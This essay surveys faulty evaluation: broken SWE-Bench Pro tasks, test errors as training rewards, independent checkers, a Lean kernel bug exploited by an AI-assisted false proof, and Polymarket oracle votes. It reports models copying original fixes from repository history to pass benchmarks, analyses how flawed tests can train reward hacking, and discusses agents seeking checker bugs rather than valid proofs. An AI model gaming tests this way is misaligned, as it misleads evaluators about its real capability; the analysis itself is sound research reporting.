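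OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter first went through the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

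The faults were of four main kinds:

- The tests insist on details that the task doesn't specify.
- The task leaves out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably guess.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- The task description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from a project called OpenLibrary, where the task description asks for a single space but the hidden test expects two. A model that follows the instructions therefore fails.

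The engineers' count may be slightly high, because they saw only tasks that had already been flagged as suspect. The true number could also be higher than either count, because nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. Tests that check too little are the most likely to have been missed, because they produce no puzzling failure to investigate. Even so, flagged tasks with this as their main fault made up 9.4% of the benchmark by the engineers' count and 4.1% by the agents'.

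The scores suggest that models were passing broken tasks. The best reported score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% of 731 tasks is 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200, it must have passed at least 56. Some of those passes could be incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted, and others could be lucky guesses or remembered answers.

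OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement. It asked for new benchmarks written by experienced programmers specifically to test models. On 22 October, Scale Labs still called the public set "contamination-resistant by design" on its SWE-Bench Pro page, which did not mention the audit.

OpenAI had something to gain from the withdrawal. The Stack reports that it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the day after the audit appeared. According to The Decoder, its previous model, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, scored 31 points on Pro and 64 to 84 on the other tests in an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. But two other companies had already criticised Pro, for partly different reasons.

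### Rejected solutions and copied ones

The first was Datacurve, a start-up that released a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, in late May. As VentureBeat describes its study, Datacurve picked 30 Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and asked a language model to judge whether each solution worked. The results of Pro's tests differed from the judge's verdicts about 32% of the time. The tests passed a solution the judge called wrong in 8.5% of cases and failed one the judge called correct in 24%.

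The last two figures, 8.5% and 24%, fit the overall error rate of about 32% if they are shares of all attempts, since they add up to about that much. They can't be the false accept rate and the false reject rate, as VentureBeat's wording implies, because the overall error rate is a weighted average of those two rates and would have to lie between 8.5% and 24%.

Datacurve's figures are rough because thirty tasks is a small sample, Datacurve has a competing product, and the judge was an unproven oracle of a kind that did worse than tests in Agarwal and colleagues' study. Still, Datacurve's main conclusion, that Pro's tests wrongly reject more work than they wrongly accept, agrees with the OpenAI audits. In one of its examples, which repeats the pylint problem, a model put some logic directly into a function and failed because the tests tried to import a private helper that existed only in the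 original programmer's version.

Datacurve also found that some models were copying the answer. Each Pro task came with the project's full history, including the commit (the saved change) that contained the original fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked it up in more than 12% of the reviewed attempts, which accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and about 18% of Opus 4.7's. Google's Gemini models did so in about 1% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its index in mid-June because models could copy solutions this way.

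The copied fixes worked, so it was correct for them to pass the tests. The mistake was to treat a pass as evidence that the model could have written the fix itself. Removing the later history from the files, as DeepSWE does, would have helped, but better tests would not have.

DeepSWE also avoids reusing old tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that DeepSWE's 113 tasks are new and that people wrote each checker by hand to test what the program does, regardless of its internal structure. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve's judge disagreed with these checkers in about 1.4% of cases. That is promising, though the figure comes from Datacurve, which built the benchmark.

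### Tests as training rewards

Developers also use tests like these to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, earns a reward for each success, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. With code, the reward is often 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Unfair tests, which make benchmark scores misleading, therefore also change how a model behaves when they are used in training.

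Let p be the chance that the model's answer is correct, a the rate at which the tests accept wrong answers, and r the rate at which they reject correct ones. The model earns a reward in two ways. It can give a correct answer that the tests accept, with probability p(1 − r), or a wrong answer that they also accept, with probability (1 − p)a. The expected reward is the sum:

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − r)p

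With perfect tests, a and r are both 0 and the expected reward is p. Otherwise, a gain in p raises the expected reward by only 1 − a − r times that gain. If a and r add up to 1, as they would if the tests passed code at random, the reward doesn't depend on p and the model learns nothing about correctness. If they add up to more than 1, the model gets more reward on average for wrong code than for correct code.

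Datacurve's figures give an idea of the size of the effect, but they need converting first. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the attempts in its sample passed:

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.5% | 24.0% | 65.5% |
| Wrong | 8.5% | 26.0% | 34.5% |
| Total | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |

Then r is 24 / 65.5, or about 37%, and a is 8.5 / 34.5, or about 25%. The multiplier 1 − a − r is about 0.39, so a 10-percentage-point gain in a model's accuracy would raise its reward by only 3.9 points. To detect the improvement, a developer would need roughly seven times as many attempts as with perfect tests.

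That is inefficient, but training would still push the model in the right direction if the errors are random. The formula assumes they are by using the same a and r for every answer. If every correct answer has the same 37% chance of being rejected, the errors average out over many attempts, and correct answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones.

The errors in SWE-bench, by contrast, recur on every attempt, so more attempts wouldn't correct them. The pylint tests reject every solution without a function called `get_annotation` and accept a correct one that has it. A model that trained on this problem would learn to use the name. If it trained on many such problems, it might learn to guess what hidden tests require, or to add features that nobody asked for in case the tests check them, as in the SymPy example. It would learn to stop as soon as the checked part worked if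 the tests checked too little.

Training can also turn a rare error into a common one, so the error rate before training is a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time, and the tests accept 10% of wrong answers (a) and reject 20% of correct ones (r). Its expected reward is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.52. Suppose it could also copy the original fix from the project's history, which always passes and so earns 1. If it did this once in 100 attempts, an auditor would barely notice. But copying earns almost twice the expected reward of solving the problem, so training will make it more frequent until the model copies whenever it can.

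Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from real training. They trained small models to write specifications, and the ten wrong specifications that passed the tests and judges all had the same kind of fault. Random errors would probably have been more varied. More training against the same checks could not have removed these faults, because the faulty specifications were already earning the reward.

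### What depended on the scores

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking whether its models could cause severe harm. In 2024, the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy, and SWE-bench was one of several evaluations OpenAI used to measure it. In the July audit, OpenAI wrote that benchmark results still informed its decisions about deployment and safety, and that flawed results could misrepresent the case for a model's safety. It didn't identify any decision that had gone wrong because of flawed results.

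For this purpose, false rejects are the more dangerous error, because they make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI removed the worst problems, although the model had not changed. Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, but the two errors don't reliably cancel out. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, moved its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS says one aim is to "ground AI safety discussions".

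Inflated scores are a greater risk for a company choosing a coding tool. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, writes that SWE-bench scores became standard in launch announcements, sales presentations and internal plans, and cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which benchmark results were a routine part of choosing a model. The choice of benchmark can also change which tool ranks first. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

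AI companies disclosed some of the problems but, as Ganhotra observes, kept reporting the scores. In its April announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI put an asterisk beside the Pro score and noted evidence of memorisation. Anthropic included a similar footnote in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7.

He proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. It would record what reviewers had checked and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and how models score on the problems known to be sound. OpenAI came close to this in 2024, when it released its reviewers' ratings for every problem they had screened. In 2026 it published the results of its audits but not the verdict on each problem. Without those verdicts, a developer can't recalculate an old score using only the sound problems, and the benchmark's builders can't easily dispute a finding. CLEVER's developers could accept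 or reject each reported error because Sosso and colleagues sent them the details.

Private benchmarks make memorisation less likely, and OpenAI has called for more of them, but they are even harder to check. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model, without saying what the tasks were or who had reviewed the tests. Nobody outside the company could find out if a third of those tests were broken.

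## Independent checkers in place of a known answer

The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro could work out what each program ought to do before they judged its tests. Elaine Weyuker was concerned in 1982 with programs for which nobody can do this, because people write them to find answers they don't yet have. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) reviewed 137 papers on automated ways of testing such programs and found five techniques. One compares the program with other programs. Metamorphic testing, the most studied, compares the program's own outputs with one another.

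### Comparing different programs

Differential testing runs two or more programs on the same input and reports any difference between their outputs. The second program, which Patel and Hierons call a reference implementation, needs to implement only the functions under test. Since nobody has to know the right output, a computer can generate the inputs, and testers often run millions of them.

In *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, Yamashita (2026) used this method on Clojure, a programming language built on Java. He ran the same operations on Clojure's collections and on those in Java's standard library. He also modelled some of Clojure's arithmetic in Lean to look for counterexamples, and compared certain calls with slightly altered versions of themselves. Many people have used Clojure's data structures since around version 1.0, so he expected to find nothing.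 The three methods revealed 17 bugs that he couldn't find in Clojure's bug tracker or on its question site.

The core tree in Clojure's dictionaries showed no mismatch in 3 million operations. The bugs were in the code around it, including the part that handles different keys with the same hash code (a number that decides where an entry goes). Random keys rarely collide like this, so testers have to create collisions on purpose to reach that code.

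A mismatch doesn't show which program is wrong, and sometimes neither is. For example, two programs can output dictionaries with the same entries in different orders, and both are correct if the requirement doesn't specify an order. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two programs that make the same mistake produce matching outputs and the mistake goes undetected. Patel and Hierons add that comparing outputs can't reveal "coincidental correctness", where a program makes an internal error but still produces the right output.

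### Comparing a program with itself

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester picks a relation that must hold between the outputs for two related inputs, then checks whether it does. For the sine function, one such relation is sin(x) = sin(π − x). The program should return the same number for 1 and for π − 1, or about 2.1416, and the tester can check this without knowing that the number is about 0.8415.

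A program that mistook radians for degrees would return 0.0175 for the first input and 0.0374 for the second, and fail. But a program that always returns 0 would pass, and so would one that gets the sign wrong and returns −sin(x). More relations help up to a point:

| Relation | Always returns 0 | Returns −sin(x) |
|---|---|---|
| sin(x) = sin(π − x) | Passes | Passes |
| sin(−x) = −sin(x) | Passes | Passes |
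| sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 | Fails | Passes |

Checking one known value, sin(π/2) = 1, would reveal the wrong sign. The round-trip check, which decompresses and recompresses a number, also uses a metamorphic relation, and it could not reveal the error in libcrux's specification.

Yamashita in effect ran a metamorphic test by making the same calls into Java code with and without a type hint. A type hint specifies what kind of value Clojure's compiler should expect, and adding one to a valid call should normally not change the result. The 17 bugs he found include faults in unhinted calls to functional interfaces, which are Java types with a single method to implement. The comparison could not have detected a fault that made the hinted and unhinted calls wrong in the same way.

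### What independence is worth

Engineers have also used comparison to keep systems running. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same requirements. The system runs all of them and normally uses the majority answer. Airbus used a two-program variant for the slats and flaps of its A310, where a large enough difference between the outputs disconnected the system. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results.

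Enthusiasts expected more from the method. Some argued that testers could stop working out correct outputs and trust any output on which two versions agreed, or that each version could be less reliable because the vote would make up for it. One suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

These hopes depended on one piece of arithmetic. The chance that two checkers, A and B, both fail on a case is the chance that A fails, multiplied by the chance that B fails when A has failed. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, the result could be any of these:

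| How often B fails when A has failed | How often both fail |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, as usual | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Always | 1 in 1,000 |

The failures are independent only in the first row, where a failure of A makes B no more likely to fail. In the last row, the second checker adds nothing. Each checker has the same individual record in every row, so testing them separately can't show which row applies.

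### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson measured how often separately written programs fail together. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, and Knight and Leveson had corrected them.

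They told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered questions by email to avoid accidentally giving hints in conversation. Each student received 15 inputs with the expected outputs for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every program.

Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. Their oracle was a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in the earlier experiment. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results differed from the oracle's, or if the program crashed. They would have missed a mistake common to all 28 programs, but such a mistake would only have strengthened their conclusion.

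The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But they failed together far too often. With the programs' individual failure rates, independence predicts about 127 inputs on which at least two fail. The experiment found 1,255:

| Programs failing on the same input | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 126 | 551 |
| 3 or more | Fewer than 1 | 704 |
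| Total | 127 | 1,255 |

Eight programs failed at once on each of two inputs. Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the totals suggest. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs altogether, so if the two versions had failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure.

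Copying between classmates can't explain this, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both universities. One of these faults arose when programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two lie in the same direction and 180 degrees if they lie in opposite directions. More than one student forgot the second case. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

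About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offer two explanations: some parts of a problem are harder than others, and compilers and testing are more likely to remove one-off slips than widespread misconceptions. If either is right, keeping programmers apart won't make their mistakes independent.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the best-known advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected strongly to Knight and Leveson's study. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and said that Knight and Leveson had not really used N-version programming. They also considered the task too small, with a six-page specification that one student implemented in 327 lines. They said UCLA's own studies had reached different results, and Avizienis also objected to the word "experiment".

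About four years later, Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They said they had followed the method as Avizienis published it. Their programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, compared with 27% in a UCLA study that reported its failure rate, although that study's inputs may have been harder. They also argued that the later UCLA study said to contradict them had counted only identical faults. This did not test whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

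UCLA's specification was longer, at 64 pages, because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. Knight and Leveson argue that this made the versions more alike, when the method relies on their being different. Their best evidence is a NASA experiment that used methods close to UCLA's, with 20 programs from four universities. Its researchers, including John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

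The critics were right that these were small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs. But anyone who wanted to multiply the failure probabilities needed to show that failures were independent, and nobody had shown this for professional programmers or larger tasks.

The reply also shows that voting helped. When Knight and Leveson grouped the programs in threes, a majority failed in about 1 case in 25,000, while a single program failed in about 1 in 1,400. That is a 17-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

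Engineers interpret the US rules for airliners as allowing a critical system to fail no more than once in a billion hours. At that rate, a tester running one system would wait an average of 114,000 years to see it fail. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at this level of reliability, and that the arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence are too weak.

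N-version programming remained a specialist method, partly because ten versions cost about ten times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with large numbers of them. The 1986 result is a reason for caution, because the harder parts of a problem are probably hard for models too, and versions written by one model also share its training.

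### A false disproof that passed two checkers

Cautious Lean users have long relied on similar redundancy, running a separately written checker as well as the kernel. Breitner, who works on Lean, says this worked well for years, with very few serious bugs. In summer 2026, however, both the kernel and the separate checker accepted a false proof.

The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that had no gaps marked "sorry". Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

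De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that each program had its own bug. Lean's kernel omitted a check on one kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but omitted an unrelated one. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day.

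Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof had passed a version of nanoda that predated the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find the kernel bug.

A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped because its code for these definitions is a port of the official kernel's and had the same bug. A long-running project aims to prove lean4lean correct, but the consistency proof had not yet reached this part. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

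### Accidents and searches

Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, but an input can also be chosen to trigger bugs in two checkers at once. Kumar's disproof combined two bugs that almost no ordinary proof would have triggered together. Lean's release notes (*Lean 4.32.2*, The Lean Language Reference, 2026) warn that someone can write a single proof that exploits both a kernel bug and an unrelated bug in another checker.

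A second independent checker multiplies the protection against accidental errors. If each checker accepts one faulty proof in 1,000, only one in a million gets past both. But a second checker may only roughly double the work for someone who is deliberately looking for bugs. If finding a bug in each checker takes a week, and one proof can combine the bugs, getting past both takes about two weeks, however rare either bug is in normal use.

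The second checker still helped, because the attack needed both bugs. Anyone who had updated nanoda in the previous week was safe, which is why the release notes urge people who handle untrustworthy proofs to update both programs.

An AI system that keeps revising a proof until the checker accepts it could find a bug in the checker without intending to. Some Lean users began to worry that agents would look for such bugs instead of finding valid proofs. Breitner wrote in December that he had not seen an agent try this unless someone had explicitly told it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made it look as if agents did this on their own.

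People were searching for bugs, though. Three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, the developers fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes. De Moura links six fixes to this work and says that nanoda caught all the problems.

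The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the 10 August release, classes three of the six as soundness bugs, which could let Lean accept a false theorem, and one more as a possible soundness bug. One of the three affected even users of Comparator, which checks a proof against a separate statement, unless they also ran a checker such as nanoda.

### Smaller kernels or more of them

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), published two days after the fix. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. He compared the stored proofs that such checkers need to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and then finds won't start either. De Moura partly answered this in his postmortem two days later, since nanoda did reject Selsam's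 examples. But Selsam was looking for bugs, so Paulson's point may still hold for ordinary use.

Paulson would rather have less to check. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definition, including the kind involved in the Collatz bug. Isabelle and related systems derive such features from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. This takes a lot of work, but Paulson thinks it makes the kernel safer. He cites Rocq, another proof assistant, where several soundness bugs came from built-in rules for pattern matching with recursive functions. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but says there were few.

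Lean's developers are also simplifying their kernel, but they first responded by adding checks. They made the kernel stricter in how it handles the definitions involved and added the exploit to a shared set of tests for Lean checkers. Comparator's online service now runs nanoda by default, and the developers track new versions of nanoda daily.

In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. One of the kernels, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Such a proof covers every input, so as far as its assumptions hold, it protects against a deliberate search for a flaw as well as an accident.

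One assumption is that the set theory behind the proof is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. Another is that the proof itself is valid. The official Lean kernel checked it, but a bug in the kernel could in principle have let an invalid proof through. The compiler and the software that runs con-leche could also contain bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. Lean users can now run both versions, and the same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both. Knight and Leveson recommended something like this in 1986, when they noted that hardware designers identify likely common failures and design against them rather than leaving diversity to chance.

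The extra kernels are hardest to use on proofs too long for any person to read. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But one recent Lean project exceeds 50 million lines, and some users are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current way of running outside kernels can't handle developments of that size.

### A faulty checker or a faulty oracle

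In the Collatz case, the checkers had bugs that made them accept a proof that broke the rules they were supposed to apply. A checker without those bugs would have rejected it. In Karazoupis's misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, the checkers worked and the fault was in the oracle, so another kernel would have accepted the proof too.

Separately written programs have the same limit when they share a specification. Knight and Leveson's students worked from one document, and a mistake in it could have appeared in all 27 programs without causing them to disagree. In an earlier experiment, Kelly and Avizienis tried to guard against this by giving programmers three specifications, each in a different language, but the same person had written all three, so the specifications could still share a mistake.

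## Token-holder votes on disputed facts

Knight and Leveson's students wrote programs that decided when to launch an interceptor, and the input contained everything the programs needed. A blockchain program that pays out bets on elections or wars also needs information about what happened in the world, which it cannot obtain by itself.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies. The copies stay identical because every computer runs the same programs on the same recorded inputs. If a program could read a news site, some computers might load a page before an editor corrected it and others afterwards, and their copies would no longer match. The programs can therefore use only what is already on the ledger, so someone has to put facts about the world there. Blockchain developers call whoever does this an oracle, and the difficulty of getting reliable facts this way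 the oracle problem.

Polymarket, a betting site founded in 2020, runs on the Polygon blockchain, according to Fortune (2024). Its users trade shares in the answers to questions. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No, so a wrong answer from the oracle moves money from the people who were right to the people who were wrong. Polymarket Guide's *What is an Oracle?* lists three oracles: Polymarket's own staff, automatic data feeds from the company Chainlink, and UMA, a separate system in which holders of a cryptocurrency vote. A data feed can settle a bet on the price of bitcoin, but many other questions need someone to interpret them.

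### From a proposal to a vote

Polymarket's documentation sets out how UMA settles a market:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, typically $750. If nobody objects within about two hours, the answer stands.
2. Anyone who disagrees can challenge the answer with an equal deposit, which opens a second round of proposals.
3. If someone challenges the second proposal too, the two sides have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence on the chat service Discord.
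4. Holders of the UMA token then vote for about two days.

In UMA, each token carries one vote. Voters submit sealed votes in the first 24 hours and reveal them in the next 24, which should stop them from copying one another. The winning answer needs votes from at least 5 million tokens, according to the Polymarket Guide, and about 65% of the votes. Besides Yes and No, voters can choose "too early" or an "unknown" option that splits the money.

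Holders earn new tokens for taking part. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, they lose some of their tokens for "voting wrong (or not voting)". In practice, "wrong" means against the majority, because the system has no other record of the right answer. Devor (2026) explains in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* that the winning side receives the tokens the losing side forfeits.

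Only 0.21% of Polymarket's markets had triggered a UMA vote in the previous 12 months, the company told Devor. But those markets include some of the largest. Bloomberg counted 230 contracts settled this way in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in combined trading, according to Outlook Money.

### Zelenskyy's suit

In May 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July. He had avoided suits since Russia invaded in 2022. *The Fraudulent Resolution of the Polymarket “Zelenskyy Suit” Market*, an anonymous brief for the losing side, quotes the rule. The answer would be Yes if Zelenskyy "is photographed or videotaped wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30", and otherwise No. The rule named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the resolution source.

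UMA had already ruled on a similar outfit, which Zelenskyy wore in Rome in May to meet the US vice-president, JD Vance. An otherwise identical market with an earlier deadline resolved to No. On 24 June he attended the NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, black trousers and a collared shirt, without a tie.

The first answer was Yes, and someone challenged it. *Polymarket’s Suit Saga* (Peaster, 2025) reports that the challengers proposed No and that someone challenged that too. Omelchenko's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* instead describes two challenges to a Yes. According to Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*, Polymarket stated on 1 July that credible reporting had not confirmed a suit. After about nine days of disputes, the token holders' vote settled the answer as No.

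By then the market had a trading volume of $242 million, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Volume counts a share every time it changes hands, so the sum at stake was smaller. More than 57% of the trading, or about $138 million, took place in the last six days, after the deadline had passed. Nothing Zelenskyy wore in those days could affect the answer, so those traders were betting on how UMA's token holders would vote.

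The argument mixed up three disputes. One was about what happened, but there was little disagreement on this because everyone had the photographs. Even so, Omelchenko describes the jacket and trousers as matching, while Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) report in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that some traders rejected the outfit because it lacked "a matching set or a tie".

People also disagreed about the meaning of "suit", which the rule did not define. The menswear writer Derek Guy concluded that the outfit met the technical definition but that most people would not recognise it as a suit. Those who voted No could also point out that the same voters had seen much the same jacket in May and decided it wasn't a suit.

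Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA community, thought this was irrelevant. DL News quotes him as saying that the criteria "ask if the media believes it is a suit". The BBC, Reuters, PBS and The New York Times had all used the word "suit". In his view, voters only had to decide which sources counted and whether those sources agreed.

*A Consensus of Credible Reporting*, a chapter of The Polymarket Guide written after the market's result, makes the case for No on those terms. It discounts tabloids and notes that The New York Times wrote "suit" in one article and "suit jacket" in another. It also objects that nobody showed he wore "a full three-piece suit", although the rule did not require a waistcoat.

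Guy's comments suggest why press reports were poor evidence of what the garment was. He said he would call it a suit in an article because that was the shortest description. But the rule was about reporting, so Hamilton's reading of it seems better. The best argument for No is that "otherwise" put the burden of proof on Yes, and that inconsistent reporting is not a consensus. English courts have also had to decide where to put the burden of proof for computer records.

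Losing traders accused large token holders of fixing the vote. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, called the accusations meritless and said there was "no evidence of manipulation." The Defiant also found no proof of it. An honest voter could have defended either answer, so the result can be explained without manipulation.

### The Ukraine minerals market

Yes was much harder to defend as an honest answer in a smaller market three months earlier, where people had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's mineral deal before April 2025. The two governments had not reached a qualifying agreement, and Polymarket published a clarification that it was too early to settle the market. Someone proposed Yes anyway, others challenged the proposal, and UMA's voters upheld it.

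*Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports that one actor with about 25% of the votes changed the outcome. Winning takes roughly 65%, so others must have voted the same way. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on these markets, suggests a reason: voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once a large holder has visibly backed something else.

Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that Polymarket admitted the market had resolved against "the expectations of our users and our clarification". The company promised to prevent a repeat but refused refunds because "this wasn't a market failure", which left the traders who had been right about the facts to bear the loss.

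### A "permanent" peace with Iran

In June 2026, UMA voters had to decide whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. Under the rule quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), the agreement had to say that the fighting was over or "will permanently cease", or otherwise make clear that the peace was meant to last. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* adds that both governments had to have signed it or publicly confirmed that they had.

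On 14 June Trump wrote that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed that the two sides had finalised a memorandum. The memorandum declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations, but it also committed them to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Trump formally signed it on 17 June, two days after the deadline, and told reporters that day that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

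So traders could disagree about whether anyone had signed in time, whether a truce with talks to follow was permanent, and whether Trump's post counted as official confirmation. UMA's voters chose Yes. Ynetnews puts the trading on this one deadline at $177 million.

Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, analysed the vote and found that the seven largest of the 565 voters held 50.3% of the votes and all chose Yes. Ynetnews concludes that seven people effectively decided the result. That may be too simple, because The Block reported during the vote that more than 99% of the voting power backed Yes. If the final count was similar, the other 558 voters would have reached the same answer without the seven, though it is unclear whether they reached it independently.

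### Paid to agree

Suppose a voter gains one token for voting with the majority and loses one for voting against it. She has read the evidence and is certain that the true answer is No, but she thinks there is a 70% chance that most votes will go to Yes. However certain she is about the facts, she can expect to lose 0.4 tokens (0.3 − 0.7) if she votes No and gain 0.4 if she votes Yes.

Economists call this a Keynesian beauty contest, after Keynes's example of a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers pick. Such a vote can still produce true answers. People who have to coordinate without a private agreement look for an option that stands out to everyone, known as a Schelling point, and the truth usually stands out. If a team has won 3–1, each voter expects the others to report that score and does the same. But if everyone expected everyone else to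 report a falsehood, the same payments would give each of them a reason to vote for it.

In the suit market, the obvious point for voters to coordinate on may have been the ruling in May rather than the outfit. A voter who thought the outfit was a suit would still have had good reason to expect a No result, especially after Polymarket's statement on 1 July.

Devor describes a market in which expectations changed while the facts stayed the same. The $12 million market asked whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping, China's president, in March 2026. Trump said he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced on Discord that he was voting Yes, and the odds of Yes rose to 96.5% without any fresh news. The votes were sealed, but voters could still announce them. After Polymarket published a clarification that credible reports did not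 agree, dozens of voters switched, and the market settled on No.

Most disputes are probably easier than these. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer before the specified time. Wen and colleagues asked five language models with web search to settle 259 disputed markets, and the best agreed with UMA on 232 (89.6%). This suggests that the votes usually follow public evidence, but it doesn't show that they are right, because the experiment treated UMA's answers as the ground truth. The models were also told to ignore pages published after the vote, but nothing else prevented them from using those pages.

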